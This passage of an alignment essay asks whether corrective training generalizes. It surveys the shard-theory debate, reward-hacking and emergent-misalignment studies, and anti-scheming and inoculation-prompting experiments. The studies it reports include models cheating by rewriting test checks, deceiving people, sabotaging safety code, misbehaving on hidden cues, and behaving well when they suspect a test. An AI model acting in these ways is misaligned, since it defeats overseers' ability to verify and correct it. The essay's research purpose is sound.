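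A bag of heuristics may also be more organized than it looks. A neuron that responds to answers leaving a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is responding to answers that end in 4 or 9. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would count it as a separate heuristic. Based on a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that such neurons may instead be parts of a mechanism that handles the units digit, and that neurons for ranges such as 200 to 290 belong to mechanisms for higher digits.

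Researchers disagree about how far the heuristics picture extends beyond arithmetic. An article in Quanta Magazine reports that researchers who look for a coherent model of the world inside a language model, such as a representation of an Othello board, tend to find disconnected fragments, some of which may contradict each other. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research on networks' inner workings has made it increasingly hard to maintain that networks rely on shallow correlations. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) grants that many earlier language models relied on misleading heuristics but denies that today's rely purely on shallow ones. Some researchers have also found signs of planning inside networks.

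Much of this dispute is about how sophisticated the heuristics are, but the objection depends more on whether they serve a common goal. A network could have a deep grasp of arithmetic without having any goals. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* is more relevant here. It reports that a language model trained by reinforcement learning acquired a wide toolkit of context-dependent hacks and a "light drive" to use them, but no general disposition to misbehave. The model usually put little effort into exploiting its environment, and it missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers. This resembles a bundle of heuristics, except that the model could sometimes find new hacks in unfamiliar environments. Even a light drive may be enough for a model to replace a hack that developers have blocked.

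### From heuristics to goals

Critics of shard theory can accept most of this evidence and still doubt that a capable system would remain a loose bundle of heuristics. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made this argument in reply to Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. Soares expects that training an AI to think well would also give it goals that nobody intended, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. He argues that once the AI was smart enough to reflect, it would notice and resolve conflicts among its shards, and the result would depend heavily on how it resolved them.

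His examples come from human behavior. People probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one by one, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care equally about nearby and distant people, either by caring more about the distant ones or less about the nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always last. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, but the unease may be what remains after reflection.

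A patch that changes the strength of a shard could therefore lose its effect once the AI reflects. But if reflection is unpredictable, it might also reinforce the patch. Patch resistance requires reflection to favour the old behaviour or something similar. Soares could answer that few of the possible outcomes are good, since he doubts that the AI would settle on diamonds in particular. That would be a reason to worry about any AI that reflects, whether or not it had been patched.

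Richard Ngo, lead author on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, has a different complaint. He thinks shard theory mostly restates a default assumption among machine learning researchers, that networks are just sets of heuristics. In his view, the interesting question is how heuristics combine into subagents (parts of a mind that pursue goals) and how these become more goal-directed at each higher level. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described intelligence similarly in *Society of Mind*. Ngo's example is that ordinary moral impulses, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a highly consequentialist utilitarian outlook. He says shard theorists are so determined to rebut the picture of an ideal maximizer that they neglect how rational agents emerge from shards.

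Turner answered that he had not ignored the question. He said he had always taken "a set of heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence, including agency. He agreed that the theory had a substantial gap between simple early shards and later ones that negotiate with each other like agents.

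Turner's answer defends shard theory, but it also weakens the theory's support for the objection. If shards can develop into planners, a network made of shards could still do a lot of search. Shard theorists also have a reason to expect the more agentic shards to gain influence. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from the sweet shop, and the shard for eating sweets would then get no further reinforcement.

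Another critic of shard theory suggests how contextual goals could turn into general ones. For example, a person might learn to become alert at the sound of crunching in a forest at night, at first only as a reflex. Later they work out that the reflex helps them avoid being ambushed by a predator. Once avoiding ambush is an explicit goal, they can plan for it by camping away from noisy waterfalls and watching for movement in the grass. From several such goals, the person may infer a broader one, such as avoiding death. The critic expects training to push advanced systems towards a single unified goal in this way, because a system with an explicit goal can work out new heuristics when its surroundings change.

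On this account, the timing of a patch matters a great deal, because the same patch could hold in an early version of a system and fail in a later one. If someone trained away the reflex before the person had an explicit goal of avoiding ambush, little would remain to restore it. Once the person had that goal, they would have a reason to take other precautions, and perhaps the same one again.

The process could also expose gaps in a good shard. Suppose a shard for protecting people responds only weakly to one kind of injury, and another shard favours plans that cause it. A planner that tries to reconcile all its shards may then choose such a plan, because no shard opposes it strongly. The protective shard would fail in the same way as a badly worded penalty.

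We can only speculate about how far this would go. People often extract general goals from their habits, but few end up with one goal that governs everything else. But patches could fail well before a system had a single governing goal. A general goal of passing tests would be enough to regenerate many kinds of test-cheating, even if the rest of the system remained a bundle of habits.

### Corrections that apply only in context

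Even a network that remained a bundle of habits might be hard to correct. Corrective training is also reinforcement in particular situations, so if learned behaviour is contextual, the correction may be too. Training in ordinary conversations might halve the strength of the coding assistant's test shard there but leave it unchanged in long automated jobs, where typing in the answers would still win with 10 points.

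Similarly, the maze team found that a cheese vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in the same place or nearby.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in commercial language models. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could behave well on the standard test questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

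Mixing good examples into the training data from the start had a similar result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. This rose to 25% when the researchers asked for the answers in the code format.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

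The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. This prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the added statement could trigger it, even when they meant the opposite.

These failures don't require the models to search for a way around the correction. The misaligned behaviour was still available, and a cue from the original training brought it out. The patches were unreliable because the models' learning was contextual, which undermines the argument that networks made of contextual heuristics can be patched reliably. It also means that people who expect patches to fail can't treat every reappearance of a bad behaviour as evidence of a persistent goal.

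If developers block a planner's preferred strategy, it may choose another, whereas developers who discover a cue may be able to extend the correction to it without provoking a substitute. But cues can be hard to find, since few testers would think to ask about something like fishing trips. The interventions often reduced misalignment even when the cues were present. With inoculation prompting, the rate of misalignment tended to be lower still when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it.

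## The optimists' case that corrections generalize

Some of the people most hopeful about current training methods argue that a correction to a trained network usually spreads to cases its developers never listed. This argument does not rely on the idea that networks are bundles of habits. If it is correct, patches could hold even in a system that does a lot of searching, and the objection would not need its second premise.

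### Christiano's partial agreement

Paul Christiano accepted most of Arbital's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy, though he doubted that anyone would build a maximizer with a list of ad hoc exceptions. He thought the problem was broader, because such a list is one kind of crude proxy for what people care about, and he didn't find the other kinds promising either. But he read the article as a case against one way of building AI. If people want a system to pursue something they can't define explicitly, they have to build one that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He expected most reasonable researchers to see this, and suspected that Yudkowsky doubted such researchers existed.

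Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether advanced agents would maximize anything. That may overstate the gap, because Christiano's writing elsewhere suggests he would expect a network that does difficult intellectual work to do some search. He writes that something vaguely consequentialist is an important part of how people think about hard problems, since they have to decide what to focus on, which approach to try and what to ignore. In his view, an AI that only predicts what an intelligent person would do probably needs some planning too, because it has to predict a planner well. If the developers didn't build that planning in, training will probably have produced it in a form they don't understand.

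Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's inference that work on aligning existing methods will not carry over to very powerful systems. He would solve the problem for existing methods first, and he thinks Yudkowsky has not thought hard enough about developers using reinforcement learning to train an agent how to think. He also imagines an agent that may start out with mistaken principles but ends up with the right ones because it defers to people. Such an agent could search as hard as it liked for ways to do what its overseers want, and it would learn more about what they want from each correction. Christiano's argument doesn't settle whether anyone can train an agent to defer like this.

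### What gradient descent changes

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, has made a more detailed case based on how training works. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast interview and puts the chance of doom at around 5%. Much of the argument concerns gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

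Pope contrasts this with evolution, which could shape the brain's learning process and reward circuitry but had to leave each person to learn their own values. Gradient descent acts directly on an AI's values and thinking. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope call AIs "white boxes" for this reason. Critics took the term to mean that developers understand what happens inside a network, but Pope later explained that it meant only that the training algorithm can access every weight, whether or not anyone understands what the weights do.

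The programmers in Yudkowsky's stories add a penalty to a utility function and leave the rest unchanged. An example with invented numbers shows how gradient descent differs. Suppose a network scores plans on three features: how much pleasure they cause, how much harm they do, and whether they involve heroin. At first it gives 10 points for each unit of pleasure and ignores the other two features. A plan involving heroin scores 90, and the developers want it to score −10.

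A penalty takes 100 points off any plan that involves heroin. Gradient descent shifts each weight in proportion to how much of that feature the heroin plan has. The plan has 9 units of pleasure, 9 of harm and 1 of "involves heroin", so the weights on pleasure and harm change most. Afterwards, a plan earns about 4.5 points per unit of pleasure, loses about 5.5 per unit of harm, and loses about 0.6 for involving heroin.

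| Plan | Pleasure | Harm the network sees | Score at first | After the penalty | After gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Give people heroin | 9 | 9 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 8.8 | 8 | 88 | 88 | −4.8 |
| Flood brains with their own opiates | 9.5 | 2 | 95 | 95 | 31.5 |

With the penalty, cocaine still ranks far above jokes. Gradient descent moves it well below them, even though the developers never mentioned cocaine, because the network already represented cocaine and heroin as harmful in similar ways. But this correction doesn't work for the last plan. The network represents that plan as only slightly harmful, perhaps because it learned about harm from ordinary cases, so the plan ranks first as soon as the network generates it.

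The result depends heavily on which features the network had already learned. Without the harm feature, the same correction would have made the weight on pleasure slightly negative, and the network would have avoided telling jokes too. Real networks are far more complicated, but I expect a similar dependence in them. Gradient descent spreads a correction across whatever features were active, which may not be the ones the developers had in mind.

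### How a few examples could cover many cases

Yudkowsky argues that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to convey a concept as complicated as "low-value". The optimists' best answer is that a network may have already learned the concept from human writing, in which case the examples only have to pick it out from the other concepts they might illustrate.

Suppose the network has 1,000 concepts that could explain why the developers object to something, and each new example rules out half of the wrong ones. About ten examples would then be enough to identify the right concept, since halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one. The correction would apply wherever that concept applies, including cases nobody has tested. A network without the concept would have to learn its whole boundary from the examples, which could take millions. The method fails if the right concept is not among the 1,000,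 or if a wrong one also fits every example.

Pope makes a similar point in the comments under his post. He says the field has made enormous progress on getting AIs not to game their specifications, mostly by using large pretrained models that already have good expectations about how to generalize from limited signals. He cites a study that fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on a limited set of examples. Versions with little pretraining relied on shortcuts or memorized the answers, while those with more pretraining tended to learn the intended linguistic rule. The study was about grammar, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the same thing happens with values.

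Everyday use of language models also gives the argument some support. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* (2024) points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once imagined a user having to write a formal criterion for what counts as a solution to a programming problem. People can now describe the code they want in ordinary language, and the model usually understands what they mean.

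Pope expects this to work better for some goals than for others, because he thinks developers' success in teaching a behaviour roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. Yudkowsky's example of a hard alignment task is to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Nobody has demonstrated this, but there are countless examples of people behaving decently, following instructions and checking one another's work. Pope would therefore train an AI on those broader behaviours and then give it the strawberry task. A commenter replied that the strawberry stands for any task that requires new science, and that these are the tasks people will want very capable AI for. A patch that generalizes well across familiar situations might not cover the plans such an AI would come up with.

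*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a more recent study, tested how much the early data matters by adding synthetic documents about AI to the text that models first trained on. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Developers who choose the early text well can therefore keep some of the benefit, but later corrections may not fully undo a bad start.

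### Knowing and caring

Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy for an AI to learn. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that this confuses knowing what humans want with caring about it. He says nobody disputes that a capable AI will be able to do the first, and that the hard part is getting it to care. The network in the table starts out in this position, since it can rate the harm of heroin accurately but gives harm no weight.

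Pope answered that the essay's argument was about the order in which networks learn things. He and Belrose think human values are easy for a network to learn and to base its decisions on. They therefore expect that, as AIs become more capable, developers will get an aligned one before they get one that could destroy civilization.

Soares expects an AI's motives to match ours within a narrow range of training and ability, and to diverge beyond it. He compares the present evidence to that of someone who trains squirrels to reproduce and sees that they do it well. The squirrels have not invented birth control, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if they were smarter.

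Pope rejects this kind of comparison. Yudkowsky had used people's love of ice cream to show how values can go wrong in a new environment. Pope replies that people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it. Evolution built the learning process in one environment and modern people learned in another, so their tastes are not a case of one trained system generalizing badly. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions, though he admits this is not easy. An essay in which Pope attacked a related argument won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

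I think Pope is right that the ice cream example is weaker than it looks, but Soares has another that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose developers trained an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, using records of his thoughts in many situations. The AI might copy his habits of thought perfectly, then use them to notice that it isn't human and to ask what it wants before helping anyone. Its behaviour could then change even though the developers' corrections had generalized as intended.

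Even if Pope is right about the order, an AI that is aligned early on has to stay aligned as it improves, which is when Yudkowsky expects patches to break. Belrose and Pope answer that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. In a discussion under a post by Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher Sam Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with them. He saw reasonable hope for such a chain, but he wanted a concrete proposal and an argument that it would work before accepting their estimate of about a 1% risk.

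### Does anything push back?

Pope also argues that alignment is unlike computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Users do try to trick chatbots into breaking rules, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would let it do so.

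Pope's 99% is the chance that training gives an AI good values, in which case it has no reason to carry out the bad plans. This is compatible with the toy model of search, where 99% was the share of bad plans a patch caught, and the patch usually failed once a system compared a million plans. An AI with good values might also protect them. People who care about their morals try to avoid being tortured into acting against them, and Pope expects an AI to similarly avoid inputs that would corrupt it. Its ability to search would then help preserve the correction.

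For the remaining 1%, Pope suggests training several AIs and having them check one another. If their failures were independent, the chance of three all failing would be one in a million. But if the same flaw in the training data caused all their failures, the chance would still be one in a hundred, and the AIs might not notice anything wrong with one another.

A commenter objected that the AI is an intelligence inside the system, and asked whether these methods would still work once the AI was thinking about them. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but said the training process is not one. They still disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI. The commenter thought most combinations of training data and objective would produce one.

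Marks gives a specific reason it might. People can only reward what looks good to them. If an AI learns to introduce subtle errors that trick its evaluators into giving a high score, training will reinforce the deception. A good concept of honesty inside the network won't help, because the mistaken scores count against it. In the example of the 1,000 concepts, those scores would rule out the right concept and leave "looks good to evaluators".

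Marks also worries about goals that fit the training data equally well. If the evaluator pressed a thumbs-up button whenever they were happy with an answer, the AI might come to value the evaluator's happiness or the button. He thinks either problem could appear suddenly as models improve, since a model can't value the button until it knows the button exists, and training won't reward tricking people until the model is good enough to succeed.

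### Testing and trying again

Developers can test a correction on an AI far more thoroughly than anyone could on a person. Belrose and Pope point out that developers can run large numbers of experiments, with and without a given change, in many simulated situations. They can also reset the AI's memory each time, so it can't adapt to what they are doing. A developer could try a hundred versions of a patch on identical copies of a model and keep the one that works best in situations that weren't part of the training.

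Soares accepts that people could solve alignment with enough time and experimentation. But he argues that developers can't safely test in advance whether an AI will behave differently once it has a real chance to escape human control, because a failure at that point could be too severe to learn from. Simulating the chance may not help, since he expects a capable AI to find ways to tell it from a real one. Developers would therefore be relying on a theory about how its behaviour will change, and first theories are often wrong, as even the successful Newtonian mechanics turned out to be at high energies.

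This limits what testing can establish, but not every patch has to pass such a test. If a patch for a fault such as cheating on programming tasks fails, developers can see the failure in ordinary use and try again. Soares's argument applies to faults that appear only when an AI could do irreversible damage.

### AI that learns while it works

The most general reply is that the optimists are describing one kind of AI. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, finds many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims plausible if future AI is trained much like today's language models, though he finds some pessimistic claims plausible too. But he expects the most powerful AI to be "brain-like". It would build a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from reinforcement which plans and thoughts are worthwhile.

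He thinks several of the optimists' arguments would not apply to such a system. A language model does not change its weights while it works on a question, but a brain-like AI would learn all the time. Even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the system the developers had tested. Controlling its inputs would also help less, because it could work out something important just by thinking.

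Byrnes also disputes Belrose and Pope's argument that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan because the network could use the same circuitry to improve its performance. He replies that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because the brain's method for adjusting desires is much cruder than gradient descent, and he expects a brain-like AI to use a similar method.

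Belrose denied that the case depends on language models. In her view, it applies to any AI that developers align by adjusting its weights directly, rather than by offering it rewards and punishments from outside. She said developers could also test continual learning by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments. If continual learning made an AI unstable, she added, the instability would damage its abilities as well as its alignment.

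Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the newspaper example. Developers can test how a patch holds up after a month of learning in environments they chose, but an AI in use for years would learn from events they hadn't anticipated. They could avoid much of this problem by collecting the AI's experiences and retraining it in batches, as a commenter under Pope's post proposed. That would also let them choose what to reward, but the AI would adapt more slowly.

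### Changes since 2023

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) still expects a shift to brain-like AI. He thinks aligning it will be much harder than most language model researchers believe, though not as hard as Yudkowsky believes. In his view, today's language models are competent largely because they imitate people, while brains get their competence entirely from reinforcement learning. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) repeats that the danger he is working on does not come from language models. Soares also seems to have kept his position, judging by the title of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

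Language models themselves have changed more, because developers now train them with much more reinforcement learning. This makes them somewhat more like the systems Byrnes worries about. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was nervous enough about this in 2025 to write an internal memo. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked its test cases, and that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. But Anthropic removed most of that deception before releasing the model, and Leike now says the memo didn't age well.

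This counts in the optimists' favour, since corrections largely worked on models with much more reinforcement learning than those Pope had in mind. However, these were faults the developers had found. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned and says choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person would be a close call. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that he is still very worried about future models, because training away misbehaviour that is easy to detect may not be enough.

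## What happens when trained models are corrected

Anthropic removed most of the deception from early versions of Claude Opus 4, but the company already knew about that fault and was testing for it. Researchers have to correct a model on some cases and test it on others to find out how well a correction generalizes.

Such a test can have three outcomes, though many real results are mixtures of them. The correction may generalize to cases that the corrective training did not include. It may hold only in contexts like those in the training. Or the model may replace the behavior the developers blocked with a substitute that serves the same end. Yudkowsky's stories predict substitutes, while the optimists predict that corrections will mostly generalize.

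### Corrections that carried over

One of the largest improvements comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as lying about work or secretly sabotaging it. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

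That is roughly a thirtyfold drop on unfamiliar cases. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness makes covert actions less common, and that the training made the awareness more common. So the models may partly have learned to behave well only when they think they are being tested, in which case the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%. The evaluations cannot measure how much higher, because they are all tests.

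In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more kinds of failure. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents invent training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The models being corrected were small and open, with about two to seven billion parameters, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

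For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, so raising a score from 40% to 70% counted as one half. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. For jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into helping with something harmful, a method had to work against nonsense suffixes, role-play and rewording.

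The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the uncorrected model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the automated audits, which were open-ended conversations of up to five turns. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so the variety of the corrective training seems to have mattered a great deal.

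These experiments could have missed some substitutes. When the agents worked on a single failure, the selection rule rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but it did not penalize methods for worsening any of the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one failure can worsen another. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, under a rule that excluded any method that made one of them significantly worse. With about 2,400 training examples, the best method reached an alignment score of 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model. So it was possible to reduce these failures together without a large rise in any of the ten, though a rise in some other failure could have gone unnoticed.

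Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence on a related question. It reports that 84% of the safety gains in its agents survived later training for helpfulness.

### Learning to respect a limit

A correction can also look successful because it has made a model overly cautious. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, designed tasks that can distinguish such caution from following a rule. In one, Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, has to complete computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing prevents it from exceeding the limit, and doing so gets more work done, so training that rewards only work also rewards violations. Shen trained one version of the model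 only to complete work and another with a penalty for any violation, then tested both on the same tasks under a strict limit and a looser one.

| Result on the computing task | Before training | Trained for work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules under the strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without a violation under the strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
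| Made lawful use of extra requests under the looser limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The version trained with the penalty usually kept to the strict limit but still used extra requests when it had permission. If it had learned to send few requests in all cases, it would not have used the extra ones.

Shen then tested the models on release tasks, which their training had never included. In these tasks, an agent prepares something for release, and the owner changes the approval rules after the agent has obtained a passing report. The agent has to notice that its report is out of date and get a new one. On 32 unseen tasks, the version trained for work alone finished without a violation 53.1% of the time, and the version trained with the penalty did so 89.1% of the time. Both did all the actual work. When the approval message itself introduced new requirements, the rates fell to 27.1% and 62.5%.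 The improvement therefore generalized to a new kind of task, although the version trained with the penalty still failed more than a third of its attempts when the message added requirements.

Most of these comparisons test prevention, because the penalty was applied while the model was learning the task. When Shen started with a model that had already learned to break the rules, further training with the penalty only partly removed the behavior.

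*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports less hopeful results. Its experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. The agents included a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid dangerous regions and a language model that handled customer records. They imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but those trained on the safe teacher imitated it considerably less well on new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated way that safe behavior depends on the task. A quadcopter may need only a small change of course to reach a new destination, but a completely different route to get there safely.

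The difference may be because Shen's agents learned from the results of their own attempts, whereas these agents copied someone else's attempts. Shen's instructions also stated the rules for each task, so an agent that had learned to find and obey stated rules could do the same on new tasks. That would help less where nobody has written the rule down.

### A penalty for one kind of cheating

More surprisingly, a correction can reduce a form of misbehaviour that it never targeted. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test based on the numbers game Countdown, in which a player combines several numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file that states the problem and another that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can pass honestly, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the check to accept any answer. The researchers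 can verify the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often a model cheats.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger model. About 1.2% of the examples happened to contain cheating. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's cheating rate to more than 96%. The model also began to cheat on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

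In the numbers game, this model nearly always rewrote the check, but on HumanEval it typically wrote the expected answers for the visible tests into its program. Locking the file that contained the check would have stopped the first kind of cheating but not the second.

As one remedy, the researchers reduced the model's reward whenever it cheated in the numbers game, where cheating always involved tampering with a file. Applying a patch while reward training continues raises problems of its own. But the penalty also reduced cheating on programming problems, where cheating didn't require tampering. As the penalty grew, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the harder LeetCode problems. The penalty seems to have weakened a broader tendency to cheat, as the optimists would expect, but it did not remove that tendency, since 15% is still five times the original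 rate on HumanEval.

Prevention worked better here too. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the first stage of training, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour at work

Other corrections have worked well in one setting and poorly in another. The best-known case comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack in realistic coding environments. The models also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research code.

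The researchers gave these models further safety training, using chat-like prompts and rewards based on human preferences. According to the summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions with tools, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in the worst evaluations. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

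More varied training can close some of this gap. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists diversified safety training among the remedies that worked in Anthropic's study. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about benchmarks. If training on conversations leaves a fault in agentic work, an obvious next step is to train on agentic work too.

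In a study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The rate rose to 65% when they changed the questions to resemble a coding task. Insecure code is the opposite of a correction, but developers use the same training procedure to make corrections. The results suggest that training on a narrow set of examples can affect behaviour far beyond them, as the optimists' argument requires, but that the effect is strongest near the examples.

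Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code with requests that gave a harmless reason for it, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not seem to become misaligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues later asked them the standard questions with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time.

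The size of these failures varies too. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code still gave misaligned answers to coding-style prompts 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate on the standard questions. The repair had helped a great deal even on the coding-style prompts, where it was weakest. The remaining failure rate may be acceptable if the failures are rude or foolish answers, but perhaps not for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day with access to important systems.

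### Misbehaviour tied to a prompt

Developers who use inoculation prompting deliberately tie bad behaviour to a context by telling the model during training that the behaviour is allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an extreme test in which a seven-billion-parameter model was trained only on reward hacks. With two of the four permission statements tried, the model was still better at solving problems properly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit depended on the added text's content.

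Khalifa and colleagues used this method in the numbers game. During training, they told two models that the environment had a loophole and explained how to use it. Both models learned to cheat nearly every time, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the explanation. They concluded that the cheating depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized it.

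For a developer who never uses that prompt again, this is a good result. But the models can still cheat, and the reported comparison was only between using the exact prompt and leaving it out. Dubiński and colleagues tested cases in between. Their training data made GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in a particular format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When they put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring out the persona, presumably because it shared words with the original prompt.

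The models in the numbers game may be less vulnerable than this, because they learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to lie from example answers. The inoculation prompt later drew misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the examples were its own, compared with 21.6% when they came from another model. Including the reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data helped reduce the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

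*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) offers a more general explanation of why suppressed behaviour comes back. Ordinary corrective training lets the model respond and then rewards or penalizes the response. A model that already behaves fairly well rarely gets halfway into a misaligned response, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. If an unusual prompt later puts it in that position, training has done little to shape what it does next. The paper's remedy is to make the model continue from openings that the trainers supply, so that the correction also covers these states.

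### Why contextual corrections are bad news for the objection

These results fit the heuristics picture well. If that picture is right, a bad habit should survive in situations the correction did not reach, and features of the training data should trigger it, whether or not they relate to a goal. It is hard to see what goal would lead a model to misbehave when someone asks for an answer as a Python string.

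The difference between chat and agentic tasks is weaker evidence, because a model with a persistent harmful goal might also behave well in chat, where it has little to gain, and misbehave once it has tools. It might even behave well in chat deliberately, to pass the tests. The odd cues are more informative because they serve no such purpose.

But the objection also requires that a correction to one habit work wherever that habit operates. The heuristics picture gives no reason to expect this, since the network learns its corrections in particular situations too. Expecting corrections to spread widely requires a separate argument, such as Pope's claim that large pretrained models already have the right concepts.

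Reinforcement learning strengthens a hack in every training environment where the model tries it and is rewarded, whether or not the developers know about it. But developers have to choose the situations for corrective training themselves, so they can easily miss some of those where the model learned the hack.

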